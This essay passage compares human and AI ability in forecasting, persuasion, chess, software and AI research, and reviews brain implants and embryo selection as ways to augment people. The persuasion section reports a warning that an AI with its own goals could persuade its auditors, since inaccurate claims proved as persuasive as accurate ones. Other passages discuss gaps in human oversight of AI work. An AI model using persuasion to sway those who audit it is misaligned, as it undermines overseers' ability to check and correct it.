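Some experiments have found a gain from combining human and AI judgments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and language models did better than groups of only people or only models. The models were more accurate individually, but the people's answers varied more. The paper also cites a study in which showing models the median human forecast raised their accuracy by 17 to 28 per cent.

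Other results are less favourable. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and 20 language models predicted how well new ventures would do. Combining the best person's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, lower than the model achieved alone. Every larger combination also did worse than that model. The researchers combined forecasts that people and models had made separately, so people and models working together might have made better forecasts.

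Good Judgment argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI. That may be true, and many leading forecasters already use AI for research. But a preregistered study described in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) found only that people with AI help were more accurate than people without it. The mixed groups and the venture contest used models that newer systems have overtaken, so it is unclear whether experts still improve the best AI forecasts.

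### When everyone asks the same AI

Using AI could also make people's mistakes more alike. Suppose 100 people each have a typical error of 100, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The typical error of the group's average answer is then about 46. If they all consult the same AI, and it reduces each person's error to 80 but raises the correlation to 0.6, the group's error rises to about 62, even though every individual has improved.

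These numbers are invented, but raters in the October 2026 oversight study also became more accurate with Gemini's help while correcting fewer of its mistakes. Groups of AI models provide some evidence that variety helps. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes an experiment in which discussion improved the forecasts of groups of different models but not of groups of copies of one model. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the best set of five forecasts came from four different models.

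People who all rely on one company's model may come to resemble the group of copies. They could avoid some of this by writing down their own forecasts before consulting AI, or by using different models. Giving each member different evidence also reduced herding among AI forecasters. Individuals have little reason to spend time on these precautions, because each person benefits from the AI's advice while the loss of variety hurts the whole group.

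### A contest in persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the study. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

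The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
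| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness also rose, but that increase could be due to chance.

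The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

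In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

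### How the 2025 prediction has fared

Narayanan and Kapoor expected trained people, especially teams with simple tools, to keep up with AI at political forecasting and persuasion. The forecasting half of the prediction has held so far. The trained team of professionals at Metaculus finished slightly ahead of AI. ForecastBench also used a group's median, and its results are more consistent with parity than with a win for AI. Both contests covered many subjects besides politics, and neither result is specific to elections. People did worse against AI in the cup, but it compared individuals rather than teams. The prediction still looks fragile, because the professionals' lead at Metaculus shrank from 20 points to about 1 in less than a year. If AI beats a current team of superforecasters by a clear margin, people were further from the limit of forecasting accuracy than Narayanan and Kapoor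 thought.

The persuasion experiments didn't test the task named in "AI as Normal Technology", which was persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuading someone to change their mind about a policy is different, and the paper had already dismissed experiments on charitable giving. The human persuaders also worked alone and with few tools. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A team with prepared answers might have closed some of the gap.

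But the results undermine the prediction's reasoning, which assumed that speed would not be decisive in persuasion. In text conversations, it apparently was. An AI that writes people's replies would remove their speed disadvantage, but then the AI would be doing most of the persuading.

Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI with goals of its own could persuade the people who audit it. In their study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An auditor might be more suspicious than a paid volunteer, and could check the claims afterwards. The persuasive effect would also fade within a few months, but that doesn't help an auditor who has to decide on the spot.

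## How the human contribution changed as machines improved: chess, software and AI research

Professional forecasters lost most of their lead over AI in less than a year, but a few rounds of one tournament can't show how people's contribution usually changes as machines improve. Chess has a decades-long record, and software and AI research have shorter ones.

### Three stages

Jan Kulveit, who later led the work on gradual disempowerment, co-wrote *Cyborg Periods* (2023), which describes a general pattern of three periods. In the "human period", people clearly do a kind of work better than machines, though machines may help a little. In the "cyborg period", teams of people and AI do better than either alone (team complementarity). In the "AI period", AI alone does about as well as a team, and a person adds nothing or makes the result worse.

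In 2023 they placed high-level company decisions in the human period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and chess in the AI period. They said some kinds of work might never reach the AI period and others might skip the cyborg period.

A comment on the post proposes telling the stages apart by asking how best to spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, all the money should go to people. In the cyborg period, it should be split between people and AI, even if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, moving even one dollar from AI to people would make the result worse. By this test, an expert could still improve the result slightly in the AI period, but spending the same fee on computing power would improve it more.

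*Cyborg Periods* argues that even a brief middle stage could be decisive. In that stage, people working with AI have more power than people had before and a clearer idea of what very advanced AI will be like. They will probably also make the main decisions about how to deploy it. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course.

The order in which different fields reach each stage also matters. If AI makes people better at negotiating before it takes over AI research, they might use it to agree on limits for AI systems. If it takes over AI research first, they would have less time to agree. Kulveit and his co-author doubt that anyone can predict the order, so they recommend getting better at correcting course and practising teamwork with AI in the fields where automation is furthest along.

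This argument is about the future, so it cannot be confirmed yet. The stages also describe who gets the best results, not who has the final say.

### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov wrote in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

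An online "freestyle" chess tournament in 2005 let people enter with any combination of players and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov reported that teams of people and machines outperformed even the strongest machines alone. He credited the amateurs' success to their skill in directing their computers towards the positions that most needed deep analysis. One tournament is weak evidence, but it suggests that people could still improve a machine's play eight years after a machine had beaten the world champion.

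Correspondence chess provides a longer record. Players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, which are programs that analyse positions and suggest moves. They can also search databases of millions of earlier games. If players added nothing useful to the engines' analysis, results would depend mainly on who had the best software and hardware.

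As engines improved, wins almost disappeared from the world championship finals. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, publishes the results of the first 32 finals, and the federation has reported the result of the 33rd:

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–14 | 88% |
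| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% |

The dip in the draw rate in the 32nd final is misleading because the player who finished last lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. The 120 games that didn't involve him produced four wins, so 97 per cent were draws.

Champions also needed fewer wins over time to take the title. The champion won six of his 16 games in the final that began in 2009, according to ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final*. The champion won only three in the final that began in 2015, according to ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*.

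Nobody won a game on the board in the 33rd final, and ten players shared the title. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, lists 126 draws and ten wins, all because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. A participant in the forum thread *ELO rating* also counted 126 draws, but no decisive games. In the next final, 54 per cent of the games had finished so far, all of them draws, according to Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

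### What the champion added

Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd world correspondence chess title. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) explains how he used to beat opponents whose engines were as good as his own. In one game, an opening guide recommended that White castle on move 21. Engines of the time also rated this move highest because it left White a pawn ahead, but Black could then block White's progress and draw. Edwards moved a rook instead, which led to a different ending that White could win. The win took until move 77, too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

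He also prepared surprises before a game began. Against the Russian correspondence champion in 2017, his 12th move was a new one that people and engines had overlooked because it seemed to lose a piece. Edwards calls it "human inspired and computer confirmed". He suggested where the machine should look, much as the freestyle amateurs had done.

By the world final, this had become much harder. In his game against Sergey Osipov, Edwards's plan depended on forcing one of Black's pawns forward, square by square. Getting it to the next square took 37 moves of manoeuvring. He thought he could force it one square further, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules count as a draw. He tried another plan, but the game was still drawn. He won the title with just two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error.

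Edwards blames neural-network engines, which he says replaced the older kind in about two years. He thinks people's main remaining hope is to exploit small advantages through very long plans, as he tried against Osipov.

Others think people no longer add anything. One participant in *ELO rating* writes that humans are "no longer competitive factors". The participant cites a 2024 qualifying event with 136 draws and one decisive game, which the loser lost by playing a move outside the engine's top five. In another game, a player lost by rejecting a move that even a weak engine would have found at once. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), another forum thread, a participant explained the draws by saying that 17 copies of the engine Stockfish were playing one another.

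But these examples come from the few games that somebody lost, where a human mistake is easy to see. If a person spots and avoids a danger that the engine missed, the game ends in a draw like almost all the others, and the person's contribution goes unnoticed. Another participant in *ELO rating* insists that human guidance is still essential in the opening, where engines can't look far enough ahead.

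### Why the draws cannot settle it

Chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. Once players almost never lose, a better player can hardly score higher than a slightly worse one. Suppose an engine on its own would lose one game in 100 to opponents of this standard and never win. It would have an 85 per cent chance of drawing all 16 games of a final. If a person's help halved the risk of losing, that chance would rise to 92 per cent. The most likely result is 16 draws either way, so the result would probably not be enough to tell whether the person had helped.

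Like most experiments on people working with generative AI, the finals also lack a comparison with AI alone, because every entrant is a person with an engine. A participant in *ELO rating* suggests entering ICCF events using only Stockfish, at three minutes a move, to see whether it draws every game. The participant expects that it would, but doesn't know anyone who would take the trouble to try.

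People who test engines use a better method. According to the same thread, they start each game from a position where one side has an advantage that leads to a win about half the time. With a slightly smaller advantage, nearly all the games would be drawn. Two engines play the position twice, swapping sides. If one wins with the advantage and draws from the weaker side, it has probably played better. Matches like these between a person with an engine and the same engine alone could measure what the person adds.

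Even a clear win for the person would not show that the help was worth its cost. A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* guesses that a million dollars of extra computing power would help an engine more than the best human partner could. If so, chess is in the AI period by the budget test, even if Edwards could still find moves his engine missed.

Edwards's account still helps date the change. If people could win by guiding engines until about 2020, they stayed useful in slow chess for more than twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. But they had days for each move, and could have contributed much less in a few seconds.

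### How fast AI is improving

After chess engines began beating people, it took decades for the benefit of human help to become hard to detect. For general AI systems, the most widely used record of progress is METR's measurements of a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours, an increase of at least sixteenfold in 15 months.

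The doubling time depends on the period and the method. METR put it at 89 days for models since 2024 and a little over six months for the whole series since 2019. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months, based on the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth. A cut of a fifth is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the fastest of these rates.

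The latest value is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It may therefore be some time before anyone can tell from this series whether progress has slowed or sped up.

A system that succeeds half the time can do a lot of work but still needs somebody to find the failures. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord that helps to show how much this matters. In his model, an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, so its chance of success shrinks steadily as the task gets longer. If T is the length of task it completes half the time, the length it completes with probability p is

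T × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

For a time horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives:

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |

So the same AI could do impressive work on a two-day project but be trusted alone only with a 15-minute job. To complete 16-hour tasks 99 per cent of the time, it would need a 69-fold increase in its time horizon, which is about six doublings, or two years at one doubling every four months. During those two years, people might add little to most tasks but still be needed to catch the failures.

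These lengths are only illustrations. Margondai and colleagues report that the horizon at 80 per cent is about a quarter as long as at 50 per cent, whereas the formula gives about a third. The gap would probably be wider at 99 per cent, where there is less evidence. The formula would also not hold for an AI that could notice and correct its own mistakes.

### An uneven frontier

Machines overtake people at some tasks before others. When researchers wrote a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA in late 2023, experts with doctorates got 65 per cent right and the best model got 39 per cent. The best models passed the experts within about a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems needed days to solve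 them. A year later, another of the company's systems reached the gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

Margondai and colleagues conclude that AI has usually taken one to two years to go from well below expert level to matching or exceeding it. They put more trust in results that someone outside the company that built the AI has checked, such as the 2025 score, which the Olympiad certified. In a study of difficult medical cases, an AI system diagnosed at least 80 per cent correctly and doctors 20 per cent, but the doctors could not search the web or consult colleagues, and the company that built the system ran the test.

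These tests have clear questions and answers that can be scored. Margondai and colleagues find that people kept an advantage in physical work, unfamiliar problems, learning from few examples, knowing the limits of their own competence, and long projects that need high reliability. Robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, according to Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026.

Some of these advantages are already out of date. Margondai and colleagues describe solving unfamiliar puzzles as one of the more durable advantages, because in 2025 the best models scored under 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people could solve. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder successor, ARC-AGI-3, on which the best model scored about half a per cent. About six months later, in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software.

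Experts' ability barely changed over the same period, and some evidence suggests that using AI could reduce it. After several clinics introduced AI for finding growths in the bowel, experienced doctors working without it found growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent. Margondai and colleagues stress that this result is contested. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect the rate, and only 19 doctors took part. Earlier tools also give some reason for optimism. In reviews of dozens of classroom studies, calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

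Flying may be the best comparison. Pilots who relied on automation kept most of their manual skill but became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing faults and deciding what to do next, which are the skills a person needs to supervise a machine.

### Software: from writing to checking

Software is a useful case for studying the middle stage because programmers adopted AI early and both their work and AI's can be tested. In field experiments with 4,867 developers, those with AI completed 26 per cent more tasks, and the least experienced gained the most. But in a randomised trial, early-2025 AI tools made 16 highly experienced developers 19 per cent slower on projects they knew well, though the developers believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

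Margondai and colleagues note that the researchers who ran the slowdown trial now regard it as historical because the tools have changed so much. Its finding about self-assessment may hold for longer. If experts can't tell whether AI is helping them, they may also misjudge whether they are helping the AI. Neither set of experiments measured what AI could do alone, so neither shows which stage programming had reached.

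As AI writes more of the code, more of the human work is deciding what to build and checking the result. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. In July 2026, He and co-authors reported that 802 developers were authoring pull requests at 2.09 times their baseline rate.

An increase of that size could widen the oversight gap in software. A developer who used to spend one day a week on reviews would need more than two days to review each change as carefully as before.

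The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Automation leaves people with the hardest tasks and takes away the routine practice that kept them good at those tasks. It also makes them monitor a machine that rarely fails, which people do badly over long periods. Junior software developers have traditionally learned by writing simple code. If AI writes it for them, fewer may become experts who can find subtle faults in code they didn't write.

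Margondai and colleagues distinguish two abilities that people often call judgement. One is knowing what you want, which people probably don't lose by handing work to a machine. The other is checking whether you got it, which may fade without practice. They suggest that organisations plant known errors in AI's work and measure how many the reviewers catch. A software company could do this cheaply, and several years of results would show whether its reviewers were keeping up.

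### AI research: who leads and who decides

The human contribution matters most for relative capability growth in AI research, because that work produces better machines. The pattern there used to resemble slow chess, with people adding most on projects long enough for them to learn from early mistakes. In a 2025 comparison on research-engineering tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. The agents in that comparison are now several generations old.

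The newest figures come from AI companies measuring their own work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had led, so a model's errors in judging its own role could affect the figure.

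A rise in Claude's share also doesn't necessarily mean that people are doing less. If people lead 74 projects and Claude adds 26 that nobody would have had time for, its share rises from zero to 26 per cent while people do as much as before. If people lead 100 projects and Claude takes over 26 of them, its share is the same but people lead 26 fewer. The two cases differ greatly in how much the company still needs its researchers.

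OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration*, the company writes that "people still set our research priorities". It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

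People also still help with the work itself. According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. METR's longer time horizons are compatible with this, because METR measures how often a model succeeds without help on tasks designed for testing. In a company, somebody may step in because the agent is stuck, the instructions were unclear, or the plan has changed.

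By this account, AI research is in the middle stage, and its division of labour resembles Licklider's, in which people choose the goals. But both companies have reasons to present their progress this way, because it impresses investors with how much AI does and reassures regulators that people still have a role.

Setting priorities is also a different kind of contribution from stepping in when an agent gets stuck. People will step in less often if agents become more reliable. Company leaders can set priorities even if AI is better than people at research, because the decision is theirs whether or not they choose well. But if agents run the experiments and summarise them, the leaders will be like directors who read only AI-written reports.

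### What chess leaves out

Edwards calls correspondence chess "the canary in the coal mine" and expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar pressure within a decade. Chess is the fullest record of people working with machines that kept improving. But it is a single case, and open-ended work differs from it in ways that could make the human contribution last for more or less time than in chess.

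Chess has complete rules and a fixed goal, so engine developers can test a change by having two versions play thousands of games, without anyone judging the results. Most work in research, management and medicine has no such test, so machines may take longer to overtake people there. This fits the pattern Margondai and colleagues describe, in which AI passed experts soonest on tasks with clear questions and checkable answers. Without such a test, people may also be slow to notice when they stop adding anything to open-ended work.

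The rules of chess fix what counts as winning, but in most work people can change what counts as success, and somebody has to say what they want. The commenter on *Cyborg Periods* who proposed the budget test makes an exception for this, saying that people's preferences and feedback would remain very valuable even in the AI period. The commenter does not know which stage such cases belong to.

Other differences suggest a shorter middle stage. A better chess engine doesn't design the next engine, whereas better AI can speed up AI research. Correspondence players compete only with people who think as slowly as they do, but a company that waits five days for a person's opinion may lose to one that doesn't. And because good chess ends in a draw, a player who is slightly worse than the engine alone can often still draw. In many businesses, results can keep improving, so even a small human mistake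 can cost money.

Chess shows that people can keep the final say after their help has become hard to detect. Correspondence players still submit every move themselves, because the federation organises contests between people. They also still want to play. Entries for the first stage of the world championship rose by 23 per cent in 2026, although the latest final started with 15 players because the organisers could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter. But nobody outside the game is worse off if a player overrules the engine and loses, whereas a hospital or an army would have much stronger reasons to take the final say away from people.

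## What brain interfaces, genetics and other augmentation can deliver

Chess engines improved while the people using them stayed much the same. Human augmentation is an attempt to improve the people too. To help people keep up with AI, it would have to raise the abilities of healthy people quickly. Most results so far come from restoring abilities that sick or injured people had lost.

### Speaking and typing through an implant

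A brain-computer interface detects the electrical activity of neurons. In a speech implant, electrodes sit in a part of the brain that controls the muscles used for talking. When a paralysed person tries to say a sentence, software matches the activity to phonemes, the sounds that make up words, and then works out which words those sounds most likely form.

Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, provides the best evidence that such an implant can help someone in everyday life. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, gave him one with 256 electrodes. It got over 99 per cent of words right in controlled tests, according to The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, and he has returned to full-time work as an environmental advocate. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) reports that he used it at home for 19 months and produced more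 than 180,000 sentences.

Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, announced on 28 October 2026 that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8 per cent of the words wrong. The company has not published a peer-reviewed paper, and 江流川 points out that it did not say whether 75 was the average speed or the highest, or whether the participant saw the sentences in advance. The trial will include only about six people. ifeng's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) explains that its main purpose is to record any harm from the device or the surgery over 12 months.

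Other implants let people type by trying to move their fingers. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Neuralink says some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

The table compares these speeds with ordinary typing and speech. It also converts them into information rates in bits per second, assuming five characters per word and one bit per character, and ignoring errors.

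| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted finger movements (2026) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink implant, imagined finger movements (2026) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Stanford speech implant (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink speech implant (2026) | 75 | 6.3 |
| University of California, San Francisco, speech implant (2023) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
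| Clear spoken narration | 160 | 13 |

For someone who cannot speak or move, 75 words a minute is a large improvement, but a healthy person can already talk twice as fast. The fastest implant in the table dates from 2023, so speed has hardly changed in three years. Accuracy has improved much more since the Stanford implant, which got 23.8 per cent of words wrong.

Implants do better at moving a cursor. Neuralink says that people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits a second, and that one of its participants passed 10 within a week. But these figures depend on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports only 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for people using a mouse, and less than half a bit a second for people using a device that needs no surgery.

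On 30 October, Musk predicted that within a few years the output of Neuralink's implant would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing", as El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports. Neuralink's target for its speech trial is lower, at 140 words a minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Its competitor Paradromics reports a benchmark of over 200 bits a second for its device, but that is how much information the hardware can carry, and nobody has communicated at that speed.

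### Ten bits a second

Musk's case for Neuralink is that people need a faster connection to computers to be "symbiotic with AI", because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that fingers are not what slows people down. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, whether people are typing, playing video games or memorising cards. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

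A skilled typist produces about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information, and the typist's output is therefore about ten bits a second. Small differences in how hard the typist strikes the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

To find out whether movement was the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. He took in about 11.8 bits a second, nearly the same rate as typing, without needing to move his hands quickly. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would also communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

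Some figures in Zheng and Meister's own table are well above 10 bits a second. They list reading at 28 to 45, recognising objects at 30 to 50, and speech at 39 in a study of 17 languages, although their calculation for spoken English gives 13. Part of the gap probably comes from how much each estimate allows for the predictability of language. A fourfold difference hardly affects their question of why the senses take in about a hundred million times more information than people use, but it would matter to someone hoping to write four times as fast.

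The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the total far higher. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories (Zimmer, 2024), which people need most to direct AI.

Matt Angle of Paradromics replied to Zheng and Meister in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He accepts a range of 10 to 50 bits a second for human thought but thinks implants still need to record far more than that, just as a speed camera must take a detailed photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. He adds that people want to see and move for themselves, not just get a task done. His company sells implants, but both points are reasonable. Neither implies that an implant would make people think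 faster.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why adding electrodes to a brain implant might not make its user think faster. More electrodes can record more neural activity and help software interpret it, but the person still has to decide what to say next. An implant might also detect a word that its user considered and rejected, so as devices pick up more brain activity, users have more to confirm or discard. Jiang does not rule out that plans form in the brain much faster than people can act on them, because the existing measurements all come from people using their own bodies.

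Suppose someone takes half an hour to write a 300-word memo. At 50 words a minute, typing accounts for only six minutes. An implant that made typing instantaneous would cut the total to 24 minutes, so the person could write 25 per cent more memos in the same time. The remaining 24 minutes are spent thinking, which a faster connection doesn't shorten.

The limit matters less for giving orders than for checking results. A director can set a company's aims in a few sentences because the people or machines carrying them out already know a great deal. But if an AI system writes 100,000 words of records a day, someone reading 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours to get through them. Even if an implant could double reading speed, the advantage would disappear once the system doubled its output.

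### Writing to the brain

A brain-computer interface can also send signals into the brain, usually by stimulating neurons with electricity. Doctors use this stimulation to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. In one experiment, an implant that produced sensations of touch helped a person control a robotic arm. These uses restore or regulate functions the brain already has, and don't give people new knowledge.

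Attempts to restore sight show how hard it is to write detailed information to the nervous system. Researchers have worked for decades on implants that stimulate cells in the eye with signals from a camera, yet Zheng and Meister report that all the patients remain legally blind. They suggest having a computer describe the scene aloud instead. Angle agrees that this is probably more useful for now, but thinks people who have lost their sight will want more than a description.

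Adding a skill would be harder still. A pianist's ability depends on a particular pair of hands, practised movements, and hearing and correcting mistakes. According to Jiang, copying the activity of one pianist's brain into another person's would work immediately only if all of these matched. Stimulation might speed up practice but not replace it. Jiang does not rule out writing facts directly into memory, but people can already learn facts quickly by reading, so an implant would have to improve on reading from a screen.

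### Merge Labs and the case for merging

Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, hopes to reach far more of the brain with less surgery. In January 2026 it announced $252 million in funding from OpenAI and other investors. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, its founders want to use ultrasound, which can travel many centimetres into the brain, while the electrodes of current implants reach only a few millimetres. Specially designed proteins in the neurons would make the neurons' activity easier to detect.

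The company has not said how it would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory expects it to use gene therapy, but no existing therapy could spread widely enough, and making one dose for an adult could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Alex Blania, one of the founders, said the work would probably take "many years". The company plans to begin with medical trials and later offer the technology to healthy people. It has not published any results from people, so it has no speed to add to the table yet.

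Altman set out his reasons for merging with machines in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He expected people and superhuman AI to come into conflict if they remained separate, like two species that both want to dominate the planet, and thought merging would put them on the same side. Blania makes the more modest argument that people need a way to use very capable AI to become more creative and understand more, or the technology will mean little to them.

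A closer connection can carry instructions between people and machines without changing the aims of either, just as a faster telephone line between two rival companies would not end their rivalry. Both arguments depend on the assumption that the connection would also bring those aims together.

### Choosing embryos

Genetic selection would raise ability in the next generation. During fertility treatment, a clinic tests several embryos and predicts a trait for each one by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to use.

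Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by about 11.5 points on average. The expected gain is

k × s

where s is the standard deviation of the predicted IQs among one couple's embryos. The number k is how many standard deviations the best embryo is expected to be above the average, which for ten embryos is 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom set s at 7.5 points, which assumes that the test can detect almost all the genetic differences that matter.

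Real tests detect far fewer. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) found a gain of about 2.5 points, which for ten embryos means s was only about 1.6. Tests have since improved, and companies now sell them. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that the American company Heliospect Genomics claimed an average gain of more than six points from ten embryos, which would require an s of about 3.9.

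| Embryos to choose from | Gain if s is 1.6 | Gain if s is 3.9 | Gain if s is 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1.9 points | 4.5 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 6.0 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 9.8 points | 18.8 points |

Heliospect's figure is a sales claim. Researchers can check a genetic test like this by how well it predicts differences between adult siblings, but nobody can yet measure the adult IQ of children whose parents used it. Many couples also have fewer than ten viable embryos, and some embryos don't lead to a birth.

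A small average gain could still make exceptional ability noticeably more common. About 0.13 per cent of people have an IQ above 145. If a large group of children gained 11.5 points each, the share above 145 in that group would rise nearly tenfold, to 1.3 per cent. A gain of 2.5 points would raise the share by about 70 per cent. However, IQ ranks people against one another, so these figures don't measure how much better such a group would be at supervising AI.

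Time is the main obstacle. A child from an embryo selected today would start work in the late 2040s at the earliest, and better genetic tests would not shorten that wait. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every seven months, the slowest rate in METR's estimates, it would double 34 times in 20 years, though nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered selecting over several generations in a laboratory, by turning cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm and combining these into new embryos. Researchers have made working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells. If the method worked safely in people, it could produce much larger gains without waiting for each generation to mature, although the children eventually born would still need about two decades to grow up.

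### Drugs, stimulation and lab-grown brain tissue

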